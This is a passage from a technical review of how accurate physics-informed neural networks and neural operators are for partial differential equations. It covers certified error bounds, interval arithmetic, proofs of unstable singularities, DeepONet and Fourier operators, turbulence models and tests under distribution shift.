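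Anwer, Chenaud and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, prove that, in general, a small loss at finitely many sample points doesn't limit the error elsewhere. For any other point inside the region, there is a smooth bump function that equals 1 at that point and is zero at every sample point, as are all its derivatives that appear in the loss. Adding a multiple of this bump to û leaves the loss unchanged but can give û any value at the chosen point. They note that a particular network may be unable to represent such a bump. In that case, a guarantee of accuracy has to come from the limit on what the network can represent, not from the loss alone.

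Limiting the residual's steepness is one way to bound it between samples. If the residual changes by at most 50 per unit of length, and every point lies within 0.001 of a sample, the residual can exceed its largest sampled value by at most 0.05. Mukherjee and colleagues prove a similar result for networks that share a common limit on their steepness. If the samples become dense and the sampled residual goes to zero, the networks converge to the true solution.

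Interval arithmetic gives a direct bound instead. The computer works with ranges in place of single numbers, rounding every lower end down and every upper end up so that the range always contains the true value. For example, x − x² has a true range of 0 to 0.25 when x is between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic puts x² between 0 and 1 and the difference between −1 and 1, which is correct but loose, because it lets x and x² vary independently. Splitting the interval into ten pieces tightens the range to between −0.1 and 0.35, which is still too loose to prove that the expression stays below 0.3. A hundred pieces give −0.01 to 0.26, which is tight enough.

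A network consists of multiplications, additions and simple curves, so a program can compute ranges for it and its derivatives in the same way. The result holds at every point, including those that training never sampled. The amount of computation rises steeply with dimension, since dividing each of three directions and time into a hundred pieces makes 100 million boxes. Mukherjee and colleagues used a program that computes tighter ranges than plain interval arithmetic, and it still took 34 minutes to bound the residual of a heat equation in one space dimension.

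### Certified bounds in 2025 and 2026

An a posteriori error bound is computed from a finished approximation, without access to the true solution. It is a worst-case guarantee, unlike a statistical error bar. Several groups have recently computed such bounds for trained networks.

The example closest to engineering in *Prediction Error Certification for PINNs* (Hillebrecht and Unger, 2025) is two-dimensional Stokes flow past a cylinder in a channel. The Stokes equations are the Navier-Stokes equations without the nonlinear term, and are a good approximation for very slow or very viscous flow. The paper's error bound combines the residual, the initial error, the boundary error and the rate at which the boundary error changes. In a preliminary test on the heat equation, leaving out the boundary terms made the error estimate far too low.

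No formula gives the constants for the cylinder, so Hillebrecht and Unger computed them on increasingly fine finite-element meshes and used the values they seemed to approach. They estimated a growth rate of about 0.014, which means an error can grow by only about 4% over three time units. The resulting bound stayed above the difference between the network's solution and a finite-element solution. They call the overestimate reasonable, but they plot the two curves without giving a ratio. By their own definition, though, the bound is an error indicator rather than a rigorous certificate, because the limits are guessed from a series of meshes. The method also requires a finite-element model of the same channel, which could have solved the Stokes equations directly.

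*Learn and Verify* (Tanaka and Yatabe, 2026) bounds the true solution between two functions without needing a stability constant, but only for ODEs of the form u′ = g(t,u). A function that starts at or below the true solution, and whose slope is never more than g, stays below it. Reversing both inequalities gives a function that stays above. The method trains one network to approximate the solution and two more to set how far the lower and upper bounds lie from that approximation, with each distance limited to a tolerance the user chooses. Interval arithmetic then checks the inequalities on 100 pieces of the time interval, halving any piece where the result is unclear. If the check succeeds, the true solution lies between the two bounds, regardless of how the networks were trained.

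Tanaka and Yatabe tested this check on the logistic equation, which describes a population that grows and levels off, in this case from 0.5 towards 2. By the end of training, the check succeeded in 98% to 100% of runs with a tolerance of 1/64, in 13% to 25% at 1/128, and in none at 1/256. They infer that the network's error was between 1/256 and 1/128, so the tolerance that worked reliably was two to four times the error. Ordinary training on this equation often settled on a wrong solution unless they added a stabilising term to the loss. Without a known solution to compare against, only a check like this would reveal the failure.

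The method can even locate a singularity. The solution of u′ = t² + u² that starts from zero becomes infinite shortly after t = 2. Tanaka and Yatabe certified that it is still finite at t = 1.9375 and is at least 14.893 there. From then on, the u² term alone forces it to infinity within 1/14.893, or about 0.067, so the blowup happens between 1.9375 and 2.005. Extending the method to fluids would be hard because the Navier-Stokes equations don't preserve the order of solutions, as the heat equation does. A rod that starts hotter everywhere than another stays hotter, but the pressure in a fluid can slow one region while speeding up another.

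Mukherjee and colleagues cover the widest range of equations. For each equation, they derive a stability constant and multiply it by a residual certified over the whole region. The calculation is simple for their two-dimensional Poisson example (−∆u = f, apart from a sign). The certified residual is 0.0321, and an eighth of that plus the tiny boundary error gives their bound of 0.00403. Most of their networks were "extreme learning machines", in which only the last layer is fitted, by least squares. These are very accurate on smooth problems in few dimensions but are not the deep networks that researchers use for turbulence.

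Huseynov and colleagues show how much the error bound depends on the growth rate used to calculate it. In one of their systems, solutions grow slowly while rotating quickly around the origin. Rotation does not change the distance between two solutions, so it should not count towards the growth of the error. A Lipschitz constant, the cruder and more common choice, limits how fast the difference between two solutions can change in any direction, so it includes the rotation. The true final error was 0.0386, while the bound was 0.0601 without the rotation and 22.7 with it.

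Huseynov and colleagues also computed lower bounds, which prove that a network's error is at least a certain size. In the rotating system the lower bound was 0.0330, close enough to the upper bound to confine the error to a narrow range. Their basic lower bound works only if the initial error grows faster than the residual could cancel it. The bound therefore drops to zero for networks with the exact initial state built in, and they have a replacement only for linear systems.

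The table gives the upper bounds beside the errors. For the Van der Pol oscillator, a nonlinear ODE, it gives the larger of the two certified values.

| Work | Equation | Upper bound | Error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Van der Pol, mildest case | 0.017 | 0.00031 | 54 |
| | Van der Pol, loosest bound | 0.069 | 0.00019 | 360 |
| | Poisson, 2D | 0.0040 | 0.0018 | 2.2 |
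| | Heat, 1D (two bounds) | 0.0035, 0.0075 | 0.0027 | 1.3, 2.8 |
| | Wave, 1D | 0.00047 | 0.00025 | 1.9 |
| | Allen–Cahn, 1D (nonlinear) | 0.041 | 0.022 | 1.9 |
| | Elasticity, 2D | 0.016 | 0.011 | 1.5 |
| Huseynov and colleagues | Growth with rotation | 0.060 | 0.039 | 1.6 |
| | Unstable oscillator | 0.023 | 0.00057 | 40 |
| | 96 decaying components | 0.000065 | 0.000000012 | 5,500 |

The PDE bounds are very tight, but the problems are easy. They have smooth solutions and at most two space dimensions, and none involves fluid flow. The bound is loosest for a system whose components decay at rates from 1 to 10,000, because it applies the slowest rate to the whole residual. It is still small enough to be useful there, whereas a bound that used the system's Lipschitz constant of 10,000 would contain exp(10,000).

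Anwer and colleagues certify the value of the solution at a chosen point. Their networks output values on a finite-element mesh, and these values fully determine the approximate solution between the mesh points. They first bound the difference between the network's solution and the finite-element solution, then the difference between the finite-element solution and the true one. The second bound is fully computable for a class of one-dimensional reaction-diffusion equations. For a single linear problem, the exact version of their correction returns the finite-element solution, and they claim no advantage over computing that solution directly. They expect the method to be worthwhile when one network is used for many loads or shapes and an approximate correction is enough.

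### Navier-Stokes

The exponential bound above holds for the Navier-Stokes equations if the network's velocity is exactly incompressible and has the right values on the boundary. To derive it, we subtract the true equation from the one the network satisfies, multiply by the velocity error and integrate over the region. The pressure drops out, and friction can only reduce the error. The rate a is the fastest rate at which the network's flow squeezes a parcel of fluid in any direction, and we can compute it from the network.

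For engineering flows, this rate is too large for the bound to be useful. If the air next to a car goes from 0 to 30 metres per second over one millimetre, the rate is 15,000 per second, and the bound allows an error to grow by a factor of 3 million in a millisecond. Friction slows the real growth in such a thin layer, and a more careful estimate would take that into account. But small errors in a turbulent flow do grow exponentially, so no proof can remove the problem entirely.

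OpenAI's singularity proof, in which an external force drives the flow, sets a further limit. The approximation û = 0 matches that flow's initial state exactly, and its residual is the force with its sign reversed, which stays bounded. But its largest error is the flow's true maximum speed, which becomes infinite. No finite constant can therefore bound the largest error for all smooth forces and all times.

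Published theorems about PINNs for Navier-Stokes cover some of the steps between training and accuracy. *Generalization Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Networks for the Incompressible Navier-Stokes Equations* (Andre-Sloan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier ones. Mishra and Molinaro bounded the error by a constant times the loss for a class of equations, and their result extends to Navier-Stokes in a periodic box. De Ryck and colleagues proved, also for a periodic box, that networks with a small error exist, and bounded the distance between a given network and the true solution. Both analyses use a specially weighted loss that practitioners rarely train with.

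Andre-Sloan and colleagues work with the standard loss and bound a different quantity, the gap between the loss at the sampled points and the loss over the whole region. For networks with two layers and limited weights, the worst gap, averaged over random choices of the points, is at most

C₁/√N₁ + C₂/√N₂

where N₁ is the number of sample points inside the region and N₂ the number at the initial time. Using four times as many points halves the bound, whatever the width of the network. This is a generalisation bound in the usual sense of machine learning, and it does not limit the solution error. A network whose loss is large everywhere satisfies it too. Nor does any of these theorems guarantee that training will find a network with a small loss, which is where PINNs for fast flows most often fail.

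Huseynov and colleagues credit Hillebrecht and Unger with an earlier a posteriori estimator that covers the Navier-Stokes equations. Hillebrecht and Unger say that the constants it needs limit it to academic examples.

### Singular solutions and computer-assisted proofs

The most accurate PINNs so far come from research in pure mathematics. *Discovery of Unstable Singularities* (Wang, Bennani and colleagues, 2025) searches for flows that become singular in three systems simpler than Navier-Stokes. The first, the Córdoba-Córdoba-Fontelos (CCF) equation, is a one-dimensional model. The second describes flow through a porous material such as soil. The third, the Boussinesq equations with a wall, closely matches a class of three-dimensional flows without viscosity.

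They looked for self-similar singularities, which keep their shape as they shrink. If the singularity forms at t = 1, each quantity in the flow has the form

(1 − t)^k Φ(y), with y = x/(1 − t)^(1+λ)

Substituting this into the equations removes time and leaves a steady equation for the shape Φ, which seems to have smooth solutions only for isolated values of λ. The singularities they wanted are unstable, meaning that the slightest disturbance pushes the flow away from them. A simulation that steps forward in time would miss them because its rounding errors grow exponentially, whereas a PINN that solves for Φ has no time steps in which errors could grow.

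The team found one new unstable solution for the CCF equation, three for the porous material and three for the Boussinesq equations, plus a candidate for a fourth. The largest residuals for the Boussinesq solutions were between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. For two of the CCF solutions they were about 10⁻¹³, close to the computer's rounding error. An earlier PINN for the Boussinesq problem had an error of about 10⁻³.

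Three choices account for most of the improvement. First, the team built the known symmetries and the decay at infinity into the formula for the solution. Second, they used a Gauss-Newton optimiser, which treats the residual as a linear function of the parameters near their current values and solves the resulting least-squares problem. The method is practical only because the networks have at most tens of thousands of parameters. Third, for some solutions they trained a second network to correct the first network's remaining error, which reduced the CCF residuals by another five orders of magnitude. They stress that they are not proposing PINNs as general-purpose solvers.

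The follow-up by Wang, Léger and colleagues (2025), *Resolving Sharp Gradients of Unstable Singularities to Machine Precision via Neural Networks*, includes a case where the error was much larger than the residual. They trained networks on the porous-material equation at the same λ from different random starting parameters. Every run reached a residual of about 10⁻⁶, yet the solutions differed from one another by about 10⁻⁴ on average and by 10⁻³ where they were steepest. At least one solution in each pair must be wrong by at least half the difference, which on average is about 50 times the residual.

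This happened because training concentrated on the steep region at the expense of the rest. When the researchers divided the residual in the loss by the local steepness of the solution, the differences fell to about 10⁻⁸, in line with the new residual. This also let them confirm a fourth unstable solution for the porous material and reduce the residuals of the known solutions of both equations to between 10⁻¹³ and 10⁻¹¹.

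A computer-assisted proof needs this precision because it has to show that an exact solution exists near the approximate one. Write the exact solution as û plus a correction. The correction has to cancel the residual δ, and it also produces a new error of its own, through the nonlinear terms, of at most Q times its square. Let K be the stability constant of the equation linearised around û. If a number ρ satisfies

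K(δ + Qρ²) ≤ ρ

then corrections smaller than ρ lead only to corrections smaller than ρ, and a fixed-point theorem shows that one of them is exact. Such a ρ exists only if δ ≤ 1/(4K²Q). With Q = 1 and K = 1,000, the residual must be below 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. With K = 1,000,000 it must be below 2.5 × 10⁻¹³, which is about the best that ordinary double-precision arithmetic allows. The values of K and Q vary greatly from problem to problem, and so does the precision a proof requires.

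The networks' residuals are maxima over a dense grid, so they can't yet be used in a proof. A proof requires bounding δ over the whole region with interval arithmetic and showing that K is no larger than claimed. The bound on K is often harder to prove. Chen and Hou have completed such a proof for the stable Boussinesq singularity and the corresponding inviscid three-dimensional flow with a wall. A PINN had been the first to find the singularity's self-similar shape, but Wang and colleagues write that the accuracy PINNs commonly reached was too low for a rigorous proof, including in that case. In September 2025, they listed a proof for the CCF equation, based on the high-precision solution, as in preparation.

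## Learning a map from problem data to solutions

An ordinary PINN represents the solution of one problem. It can cover a family of problems if it takes extra inputs, such as the viscosity and step height in Jiang and colleagues' network, but only when a few numbers describe everything that varies. Often a whole function varies, such as the permeability of an aquifer, which changes from point to point.

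An operator is a map that takes one function and returns another. For the heated rod, one operator takes the starting temperature g(x) and returns the temperature at t = 0.1. If g is c₁ sin(πx) + c₂ sin(2πx), it returns 0.3727c₁ sin(πx) + 0.0193c₂ sin(2πx). The second factor is smaller because the narrower wave decays faster. A classical solver has to run again for each new g, whereas a neural operator is a network trained to approximate the whole map, so a new g needs only one evaluation and no further training.

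The input has to include everything that determines the solution. *Generalized Neural Operator for Parametric and Boundary-Value Problems* (Li, Sun and Wang, 2026) proves that an operator given only the initial state cannot represent a family of problems whose parameters or boundary conditions vary. For example, if rods with diffusivities 1 and 2 both start from sin(πx), their middle temperatures at t = 0.1 are 0.3727 and 0.1389. A network that receives only the starting temperature must give the same answer for both. Training it on equal numbers of each with a squared-error loss leads it to predict the average, 0.2558, which is wrong for both rods. Some networks infer the missing parameter from earlier snapshots, but they cannot infer a later change in boundary temperature that way.

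### DeepONet

DeepONet, which Lu and colleagues introduced in 2019, combines two networks. The branch network takes the values of the input function at m fixed points, called sensors, and returns p coefficients. The trunk network takes a position y and returns the values of p shapes at that position. The prediction is the inner product of the two lists:

G(g)(y) ≈ β₁(g) τ₁(y) + β₂(g) τ₂(y) + … + βₚ(g) τₚ(y)

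For rods that start from a mixture of sin(πx) and sin(2πx), two sensors and two shapes are enough for an exact answer. The sensors are at x = 1/4 and x = 3/4, with readings g₁ and g₂. The shapes are sin(πy) and sin(2πy), with coefficients β₁ = 0.2635(g₁ + g₂) and β₂ = 0.0096(g₁ − g₂).

This DeepONet fails on a rod that starts from sin(3πx). Both sensors then read 0.7071, exactly as they do for sin(πx), so it predicts a middle temperature of 0.3727 when the true temperature is almost zero everywhere. With more sensors, the two starting temperatures would give different readings. The sensors need not be evenly spaced, but *Learning in latent spaces improves the predictive accuracy of deep neural operators* (2023) points out that their locations must be the same for every input function. This is inconvenient when the data come from different meshes.

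*A Mathematical Guide to Operator Learning* (2023) links DeepONet's performance to low-rank approximation, the idea behind proper orthogonal decomposition (POD). DeepONet, however, learns its shapes during training, and its branch network computes their weights without solving any equations. *Error estimates for DeepOnets* (2021) proves that, for a very broad class of operators and any error tolerance, some DeepONet meets that tolerance, but the theorem puts no upper limit on the size required.

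### The Fourier neural operator

The operator for the heated rod is simpler when one writes the temperature as a sum of sine waves. It multiplies the amplitude of sin(πx) by 0.3727, sin(2πx) by 0.0193 and sin(3πx) by 0.0001. A network could therefore split the input into these waves, multiply the first two amplitudes by learned numbers, discard the other waves and add the two back together, with almost no loss of accuracy.

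The Fourier neural operator, from *Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations* (Li, Kovachki and colleagues, 2020), repeats this procedure in several layers and uses the waves of a periodic box. A small network first turns the input at each point into a longer list of numbers v₀(x), 32 of them in the two-dimensional tests. Each layer then computes

vₗ₊₁(x) = σ( W vₗ(x) + F⁻¹[ R(k) · (F vₗ)(k) ](x) )

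Reading from the inside out:

- F is the Fourier transform, which gives the amplitude of the wave at each frequency k.
- R(k) is a learned matrix for each of the lowest frequencies, 12 per direction in those tests, and zero for all higher ones.
- F⁻¹ turns the waves back into a function of position.
- W is a learned matrix that acts on each point separately.
- σ is a simple nonlinear function, as in an ordinary network.

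After four such layers, a last small network turns the list at each point into the predicted solution.

The output can still contain high frequencies after the network discards them, because the nonlinear function creates new ones. Squaring sin(x), for instance, gives (1 − cos 2x)/2, which has twice the frequency. In one of the fluid tests by Li and colleagues, cutting off the true solution at 20 frequencies caused an error of about 2%, while their network, with only 12 learned frequencies, had an error below 1%.

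According to *Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Neural Operators for Parametric PDEs* (2025), the main reason for working with frequencies is that each wave extends over the whole region, so a single layer connects every point to every other, as the pressure in a fluid does. Linking all pairs of points on a 64 × 64 grid directly would take about 17 million operations. The fast Fourier transform needs on the order of 50,000, but it requires an evenly spaced grid. Because the weights belong to frequencies rather than grid points, the trained network also runs on finer grids, although this does not guarantee that it is accurate there. The waves are periodic, but the pointwise term W lets the network handle other boundary conditions.

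### Making a training set for Darcy flow

The standard test problem for neural operators is Darcy flow, the slow flow of a fluid through a porous medium such as soil or rock. In a square with zero pressure at its edges, it obeys

−∇·(a∇u) = f

where u is the pressure, a the permeability (how easily fluid passes through each point) and f a source of fluid. The operator takes a and returns u.

The operator that maps a to u is nonlinear, even though the equation is linear in u. In one dimension with f = 1 and constant a, the solution is x(1 − x)/(2a), which peaks at 0.0417 for a = 3 and at 0.0104 for a = 12. At the average permeability, 7.5, the peak is 0.0167, but the average of the two peaks is 0.0260. A network therefore cannot rely on linear interpolation in a between its training solutions.

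To make one training example, a program draws a smooth random field and sets a to 12 where the field is above a threshold and to 3 elsewhere, which gives an irregular pattern of two materials. A classical solver then computes u for this pattern with f = 1. Li and colleagues used 1,000 such pairs of a and u for training and 200 for testing. The loss measures the difference between the predicted and stored solutions and does not contain the equation.

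### Accuracy on problems like the training problems

The test patterns come from the same random procedure as the training patterns, so the error on them measures in-distribution accuracy. It doesn't show how the network would perform with three materials or a different source.

Huang and colleagues measured how this accuracy depends on the amount of data. They trained the original Fourier operator on 100 to 2,000 Darcy solutions, with grids from 64 × 64 to 512 × 512, and ran each combination three times. They took the reference solutions from grids twice as fine.

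| Training solutions | Error, range over the four grids |
|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7–6.0% |
| 250 | 1.6–2.5% |
| 500 | 0.9–1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.58–0.78% |
| 2,000 | 0.44–0.60% |

Training on 500 solutions instead of 100 cuts the error about fivefold, but training on 2,000 instead of 1,000 cuts it only by about a quarter. If each further doubling also cut the error by a quarter, reaching 0.1% would take roughly 100,000 solutions. Refining the grid hardly changes the network's error, whereas it would reduce a classical solver's.

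Huang and colleagues' errors for Darcy flow were 0.6 to 0.7 times those Li and colleagues had reported. They also cite an independent re-run on the original data for three equations. With the outputs rescaled in the usual way, its errors were 1.3 to 2.2 times the published ones, though partly on coarser grids and with a different prediction target. So the published accuracy seems to hold to within a factor of about two.

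Learning Navier-Stokes flow takes more data than learning Darcy flow. Li and colleagues trained a network on two-dimensional Navier-Stokes flows in a periodic box, using the first 10 time units of each flow to predict the rest. At a viscosity of 0.001, 1,000 training flows gave an error of 0.9%. At a viscosity of 0.0001, the error was at least 15% with 1,000 flows and still about 8% with 10,000, even though the prediction covered a shorter time.

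The best type of network also depends on the problem. In Huang and colleagues' analysis of published benchmarks, the Fourier operator beat the U-Net, a network originally designed for medical images, on all 11 tasks in one benchmark suite but on only 20% of the tasks in another.

### Fixed shapes and moving fronts

However well it is trained, a DeepONet with p shapes cannot be more accurate on average than the best set of p fixed shapes. For Darcy flow, Huang and colleagues found these best shapes by applying POD to 2,000 solutions. Thirty shapes left an error of 2.1%, and matching the Fourier operator's accuracy took 125 to 335 shapes.

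Moving fronts are much harder, as they are for reduced-order models. Suppose a narrow pulse can be in any of 100 positions that do not overlap. A weighted sum of 50 fixed shapes can capture, on average, at most half of the pulse's squared L2 norm, which leaves a relative L2 error of about 71%. A formula that can move a shape needs only one shape and its position.

Lanthaler, Hadorn and colleagues (2022) turned this argument into a theorem in *Nonlinear Reconstruction for Operator Learning of PDEs with Discontinuities*. For the convection (or advection) equation with a rectangular block of random height, width and position as the initial shape, they proved that the average error of a DeepONet is at least a constant divided by p, and at least a constant divided by the number of sensors. Halving the error therefore requires at least doubling both p and the number of sensors, which makes the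 network about four times as large. The same limit applies to any method that adds up fixed shapes, which they call linear reconstruction.

The Fourier operator avoids the limit because its output is not a sum of fixed shapes. Lanthaler and colleagues proved that, for the moving block, the operator's size needs to grow only with the square of log(1/ε), where ε is the error, and that one learned frequency is enough. Their network extracts the block's height, width and position from the input, then outputs the moved block. They also proposed shift-DeepONet, in which two additional networks stretch and move the shapes according to the input.

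They tested the networks on four problems whose solutions contain jumps. The table gives the median error over 128 test cases, measured as the average absolute error divided by the average absolute size of the solution.

| Problem | DeepONet | Shift-DeepONet | Fourier operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advection | 7.95% | 2.76% | 0.71% |
| Burgers without viscosity | 28.5% | 7.83% | 1.57% |
| Gas in a shock tube | 4.22% | 2.76% | 1.56% |
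| Gas in two dimensions | 0.89% | 0.12% | 0.12% |

In the advection test, the correct solution was just the initial block moved by 0.125, but DeepONet still had an error of 8%. On Burgers' equation, where smooth initial velocities steepen into several shocks, it did worse than two ordinary image-processing networks. In two dimensions, every method had small errors, possibly because the initial states varied less and the reference grid was coarser.

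The experiments agree with the theory, but the theorems show only that a small, accurate Fourier operator exists, not that training will find it. An average error is also a poor guide to where a shock is. For a block of width 0.2, an error of 0.71% could come from placing a perfect block 0.0007 too far to one side or from smearing its edges.

### Training on the equation as well as on data

A physics-informed neural operator adds the PINN idea to operator learning. Its loss is

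L = average squared residual of the predicted solutions + γ × average squared difference from known solutions

where both averages run over many different inputs. With γ = 0, training uses no known solutions at all. It still needs a collection of inputs, such as initial flow fields, but these can come from a cheap simulation, a random generator or measurements.

How much computation this saves depends on how much residuals require compared with solutions. Few papers report that comparison, so Huang and colleagues rate the evidence for these operators as moderate. The limits of the residual as a measure of accuracy apply here too.

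LESnets, from *A hybrid framework integrating physics-informed neural operators with conventional methods for turbulence* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is trained this way to advance turbulent flow between two walls. From one flow field, it predicts the field half a time unit or one time unit later, which the classical solver reaches in 100 or 200 steps, and then uses that prediction as its next input. The residual comes from the equations of large-eddy simulation, and zero velocity at the walls is a hard constraint.

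The network is a Fourier operator that transforms each direction separately and adds the results. With 12 frequencies in each of three directions, it needs 12 + 12 + 12 = 36 weight matrices per layer, whereas a full three-dimensional version would need on the order of 12³ = 1,728.

Zhao and colleagues tested LESnets at friction Reynolds numbers of 180, 590, 1,000 and 2,000, comparing it with a classical large-eddy simulation on the same grid and with two operators trained on data. At 180 and 590, the mean velocity and fluctuation strength it predicted stayed close to the classical results over 800 predictions. At the two higher values, they added a wall model, a formula for the friction that the coarse grid cannot resolve. With this model, LESnets was more accurate than both data-trained operators at 1,000. At 2,000, it was about as good as one of them, and the other diverged.

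In the run at 180, the largest eddies turned over about 34 times, whereas the channel-flow PINN of Wang and colleagues covered only about one turnover. But LESnets resolves only the large eddies, while that PINN was meant to resolve all of them.

The second test, turbulent flow over a row of hills, is closer to engineering problems because the flow separates behind each crest and reattaches further down. At a Reynolds number of 5,600, the mean velocities and turbulent stresses from LESnets agreed well with those from a classical large-eddy simulation on the same grid. Both methods used about 250 times fewer grid points than direct simulation.

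Zhao and colleagues then trained a second model for a Reynolds number of 10,595, reusing the initial fields from the Reynolds number of 5,600 and changing only the viscosity in the loss. The results again stayed close to the classical solver's. This is the paper's best argument for training on the equation, since an operator trained on data would have needed new simulations. At both Reynolds numbers, though, LESnets inherits the errors of the wall model and the coarse grid.

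### A transformer for three-dimensional turbulence

Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Transformer operator for the prediction of three-dimensional turbulence*, replaced the Fourier layers with a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Their flow fills a periodic box with 32 grid points in each direction. The network cuts the box into 512 cubes of 4 × 4 × 4 points and turns each cube into a list of numbers. From this list it computes three vectors for cube i, a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The cube's new representation is a weighted average of the values of all cubes,

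zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ, with Aᵢⱼ proportional to exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

where d is the length of the vectors. The weights Aᵢⱼ therefore depend on the current flow, while a Fourier layer uses the same learned weights for every flow.

The size of the cubes mattered more than the number of layers or the width of the network. Cubes of 2 × 2 × 2 points gave too much energy in the large eddies. They also meant 4,096 cubes and 64 times as many pairs to compare as with cubes of 4 × 4 × 4 points. Cubes of 8 × 8 × 8 points lost the small eddies.

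Guo and colleagues trained the transformer on the equations of large-eddy simulation, without using known solutions, and compared it with a Fourier operator trained the same way. When turbulence decayed from a fully developed state, both remained stable for 250 time steps after training on 10, and the transformer was somewhat more accurate. From random initial states, the Fourier operator became unstable after about one turnover of the large eddies, while the transformer still followed the classical results after five turnovers. When a force kept the turbulence going, the transformer predicted the energy at each eddy size well, but the Fourier operator failed.

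The test with random initial states again shows that a smaller residual does not mean a more accurate solution. The Fourier operator had a lower residual loss (0.097 against 0.167) but a higher test error (0.093 against 0.086).

The transformer used about a fifth of the Fourier operator's memory. It still had 334 million parameters, although 98,304 velocity values completely describe the flow, which had a modest Reynolds number and no walls. A version with a tenth as many parameters did equally well on decaying turbulence but lost too much energy in the forced case. The same research group produced these results, LESnets and the Fourier operator used for comparison.

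### Irregular shapes

Guo and colleagues' transformer works only on regular grids, as does the fast Fourier transform. Most objects that engineers study do not fit such a grid, so engineers need some way to describe the shape to the network.

The simplest way is a mask, which marks each grid point as solid or fluid. LESnets uses one for its hills and sets the velocity to zero at every solid point. But the velocity then changes abruptly between grid points near the curved surface, which makes the derivatives in the residual inaccurate. Zhao and colleagues correct this with the classical immersed boundary method. Along each grid line, the method fits a polynomial that is zero exactly at the surface, then uses it to assign artificial values to the solid points.

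Another approach stretches the irregular region into a rectangle and solves the problem there. In 2023, Zongyi Li and colleagues published a Fourier operator that learns how to stretch the region. The approach works best when all the shapes are variations of one basic shape, such as wings with different profiles.

An operator can also do without a regular grid. The general form of a neural operator replaces the Fourier step with an integral,

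∫ κ(x, y, a(x), a(y)) v(y) dy

where κ is a small network that determines how strongly point y influences point x. A program can approximate this integral by a sum over the points of any mesh. The Fourier layer is the special case in which κ depends only on x − y. The general form costs more to compute, and according to Li and colleagues, the earlier operators of this kind did not converge on their turbulent Navier-Stokes flows.

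## Accuracy on conditions, shapes and grids absent from training

Most of the errors given above for neural operators are in-distribution errors, but engineers often need answers for problems unlike those in the training set. Researchers call this difference a distribution shift.

### Five kinds of shift

Suppose a network has learned from simulations of flow past a cylinder at Reynolds numbers from 10 to 40, where the flow is steady. A new problem can differ from these in several ways:

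- The Reynolds number is 23.7, which lies inside the trained range but happens not to be in the training set.
- The Reynolds number is 8, which lies outside the range, although the flow is still steady.
- The fluid enters faster at the top of the channel than at the bottom, or a new force acts on it. These are new boundary conditions and new forcing, and an unfamiliar kind of initial state poses a similar problem.
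- The cylinder is now a square block, which is a new geometry.
- The Reynolds number is 100, and the cylinder sheds vortices. This is a new physical regime, because the flow does something that no training flow did. The onset of turbulence is another example.

Most papers report the error from a random train-test split, in which developers train the network on most of the generated problems and test it on the rest. This measures in-distribution accuracy, so it covers only the Re = 23.7 case.

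A model can pass such a test and still be badly wrong outside the range it was trained on. At t = 0.1, the temperature at the middle of the heated rod is e^(−0.987κ), where κ is the diffusivity. A quadratic curve through the exact values at κ = 1, 1.5 and 2 is accurate to within 1% everywhere between 1 and 2, so it would do very well on a random test in that range. At κ = 4, the curve gives 0.350, but the true value is 0.019.

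More test problems of the same kind would not help. Let err(a) be the error on problem a, and let p(a) and q(a) be how often that problem occurs in training and in use. A random split measures

E_train = ∫ err(a) p(a) da

while the user needs E_use, the same integral with q in place of p. If no problem is more than M times as common in use as in training, then E_use ≤ M × E_train. But if some problems in use never occur in training, no finite M exists, and the measured error puts no limit on the error in use. A split can measure even less than this if it separates individual snapshots instead of whole simulations, because a test snapshot may then be one time step away from a training snapshot.

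Huang and colleagues graded published claims about learned solvers by the quality of their evidence and found that claims of generalisation and speed had the weakest support. However, several experiments from 2026 deliberately test other shifts from the training data.

### New boundaries, shapes and forces

A network that has learned its task perfectly can still fail when the boundary conditions change. Suppose a network returns the exact temperature at t = 0.1 for any rod whose ends stay at zero. It is then given a rod whose ends stay at one degree and whose starting temperature is 1 + sin(πx). The true temperature in the middle at t = 0.1 is 1.373, but the network returns 0.847 because its only input is the starting temperature and it still treats the ends as if they were at zero. *One Operator to Rule Them All?* (2026) argues that many benchmarks hide this problem because their boundary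 conditions are fixed or vary little. A model can do well on new forces and new grids in such a benchmark and still fail badly when the boundary conditions change.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Neural Physics Solvers* (Wei, Ooi and colleagues, 2026) tested neural solvers on new geometries for steady two-dimensional Navier-Stokes flow at Re = 500. The training set had 45 channel layouts with one to three inlets, and the test layouts had four. The paper compared a U-Net trained only on known solutions with its own method, NOVA, which also uses the equation.

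NOVA starts from a U-Net whose layers, except the last, train briefly on known solutions. For a given problem, these layers produce a set of shapes f₁, f₂ and so on, and the prediction is a weighted sum of them:

û = θ₁f₁ + θ₂f₂ + …

For each new problem, NOVA fits the weights θ by least squares so that û comes as close as possible to satisfying the equation and the boundary conditions. For a nonlinear equation, it holds the nonlinear factors at their last estimate, solves for the weights, and repeats. This resembles a reduced-order model, except that the network produces the shapes and can adapt them to the geometry. NOVA also searches through 200 variants of the U-Net for one that works well with the least-squares step.

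The paper includes two other tests. In one, two reacting chemicals started from random noise in training and from regular geometric patterns in the test. The other used a nonlinear heat equation with three new source terms, and these also changed the boundary values. The table gives root-mean-square errors.

| Change | Method | Error on familiar problems | Error after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
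| Four inlets | U-Net | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| | NOVA | 0.044 | 0.095 |
| New starting patterns | Fourier operator | 0.0081 | 0.79 |
| | U-Net | 0.061 | 0.35 |
| | NOVA | 0.0029 | 0.0046 |
| New heat sources | U-Net | 0.15 | 0.45 to 0.97 |
| | NOVA | 0.0030 | 0.0026 to 0.030 |

In the flow test, the extra inlet slightly more than doubled the error for both methods. Using the equation made the predictions about five times as accurate but did not make them less sensitive to the extra inlet. NOVA's largest error at any point was still 1.9, in units where the fluid enters at speed 1.

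For the chemicals, the Fourier operator's relative error rose from 12% to 310%, which is worse than predicting zero everywhere. NOVA's relative error fell from 3.4% to 1.8%, even though its root-mean-square error rose, because the new solutions were larger.

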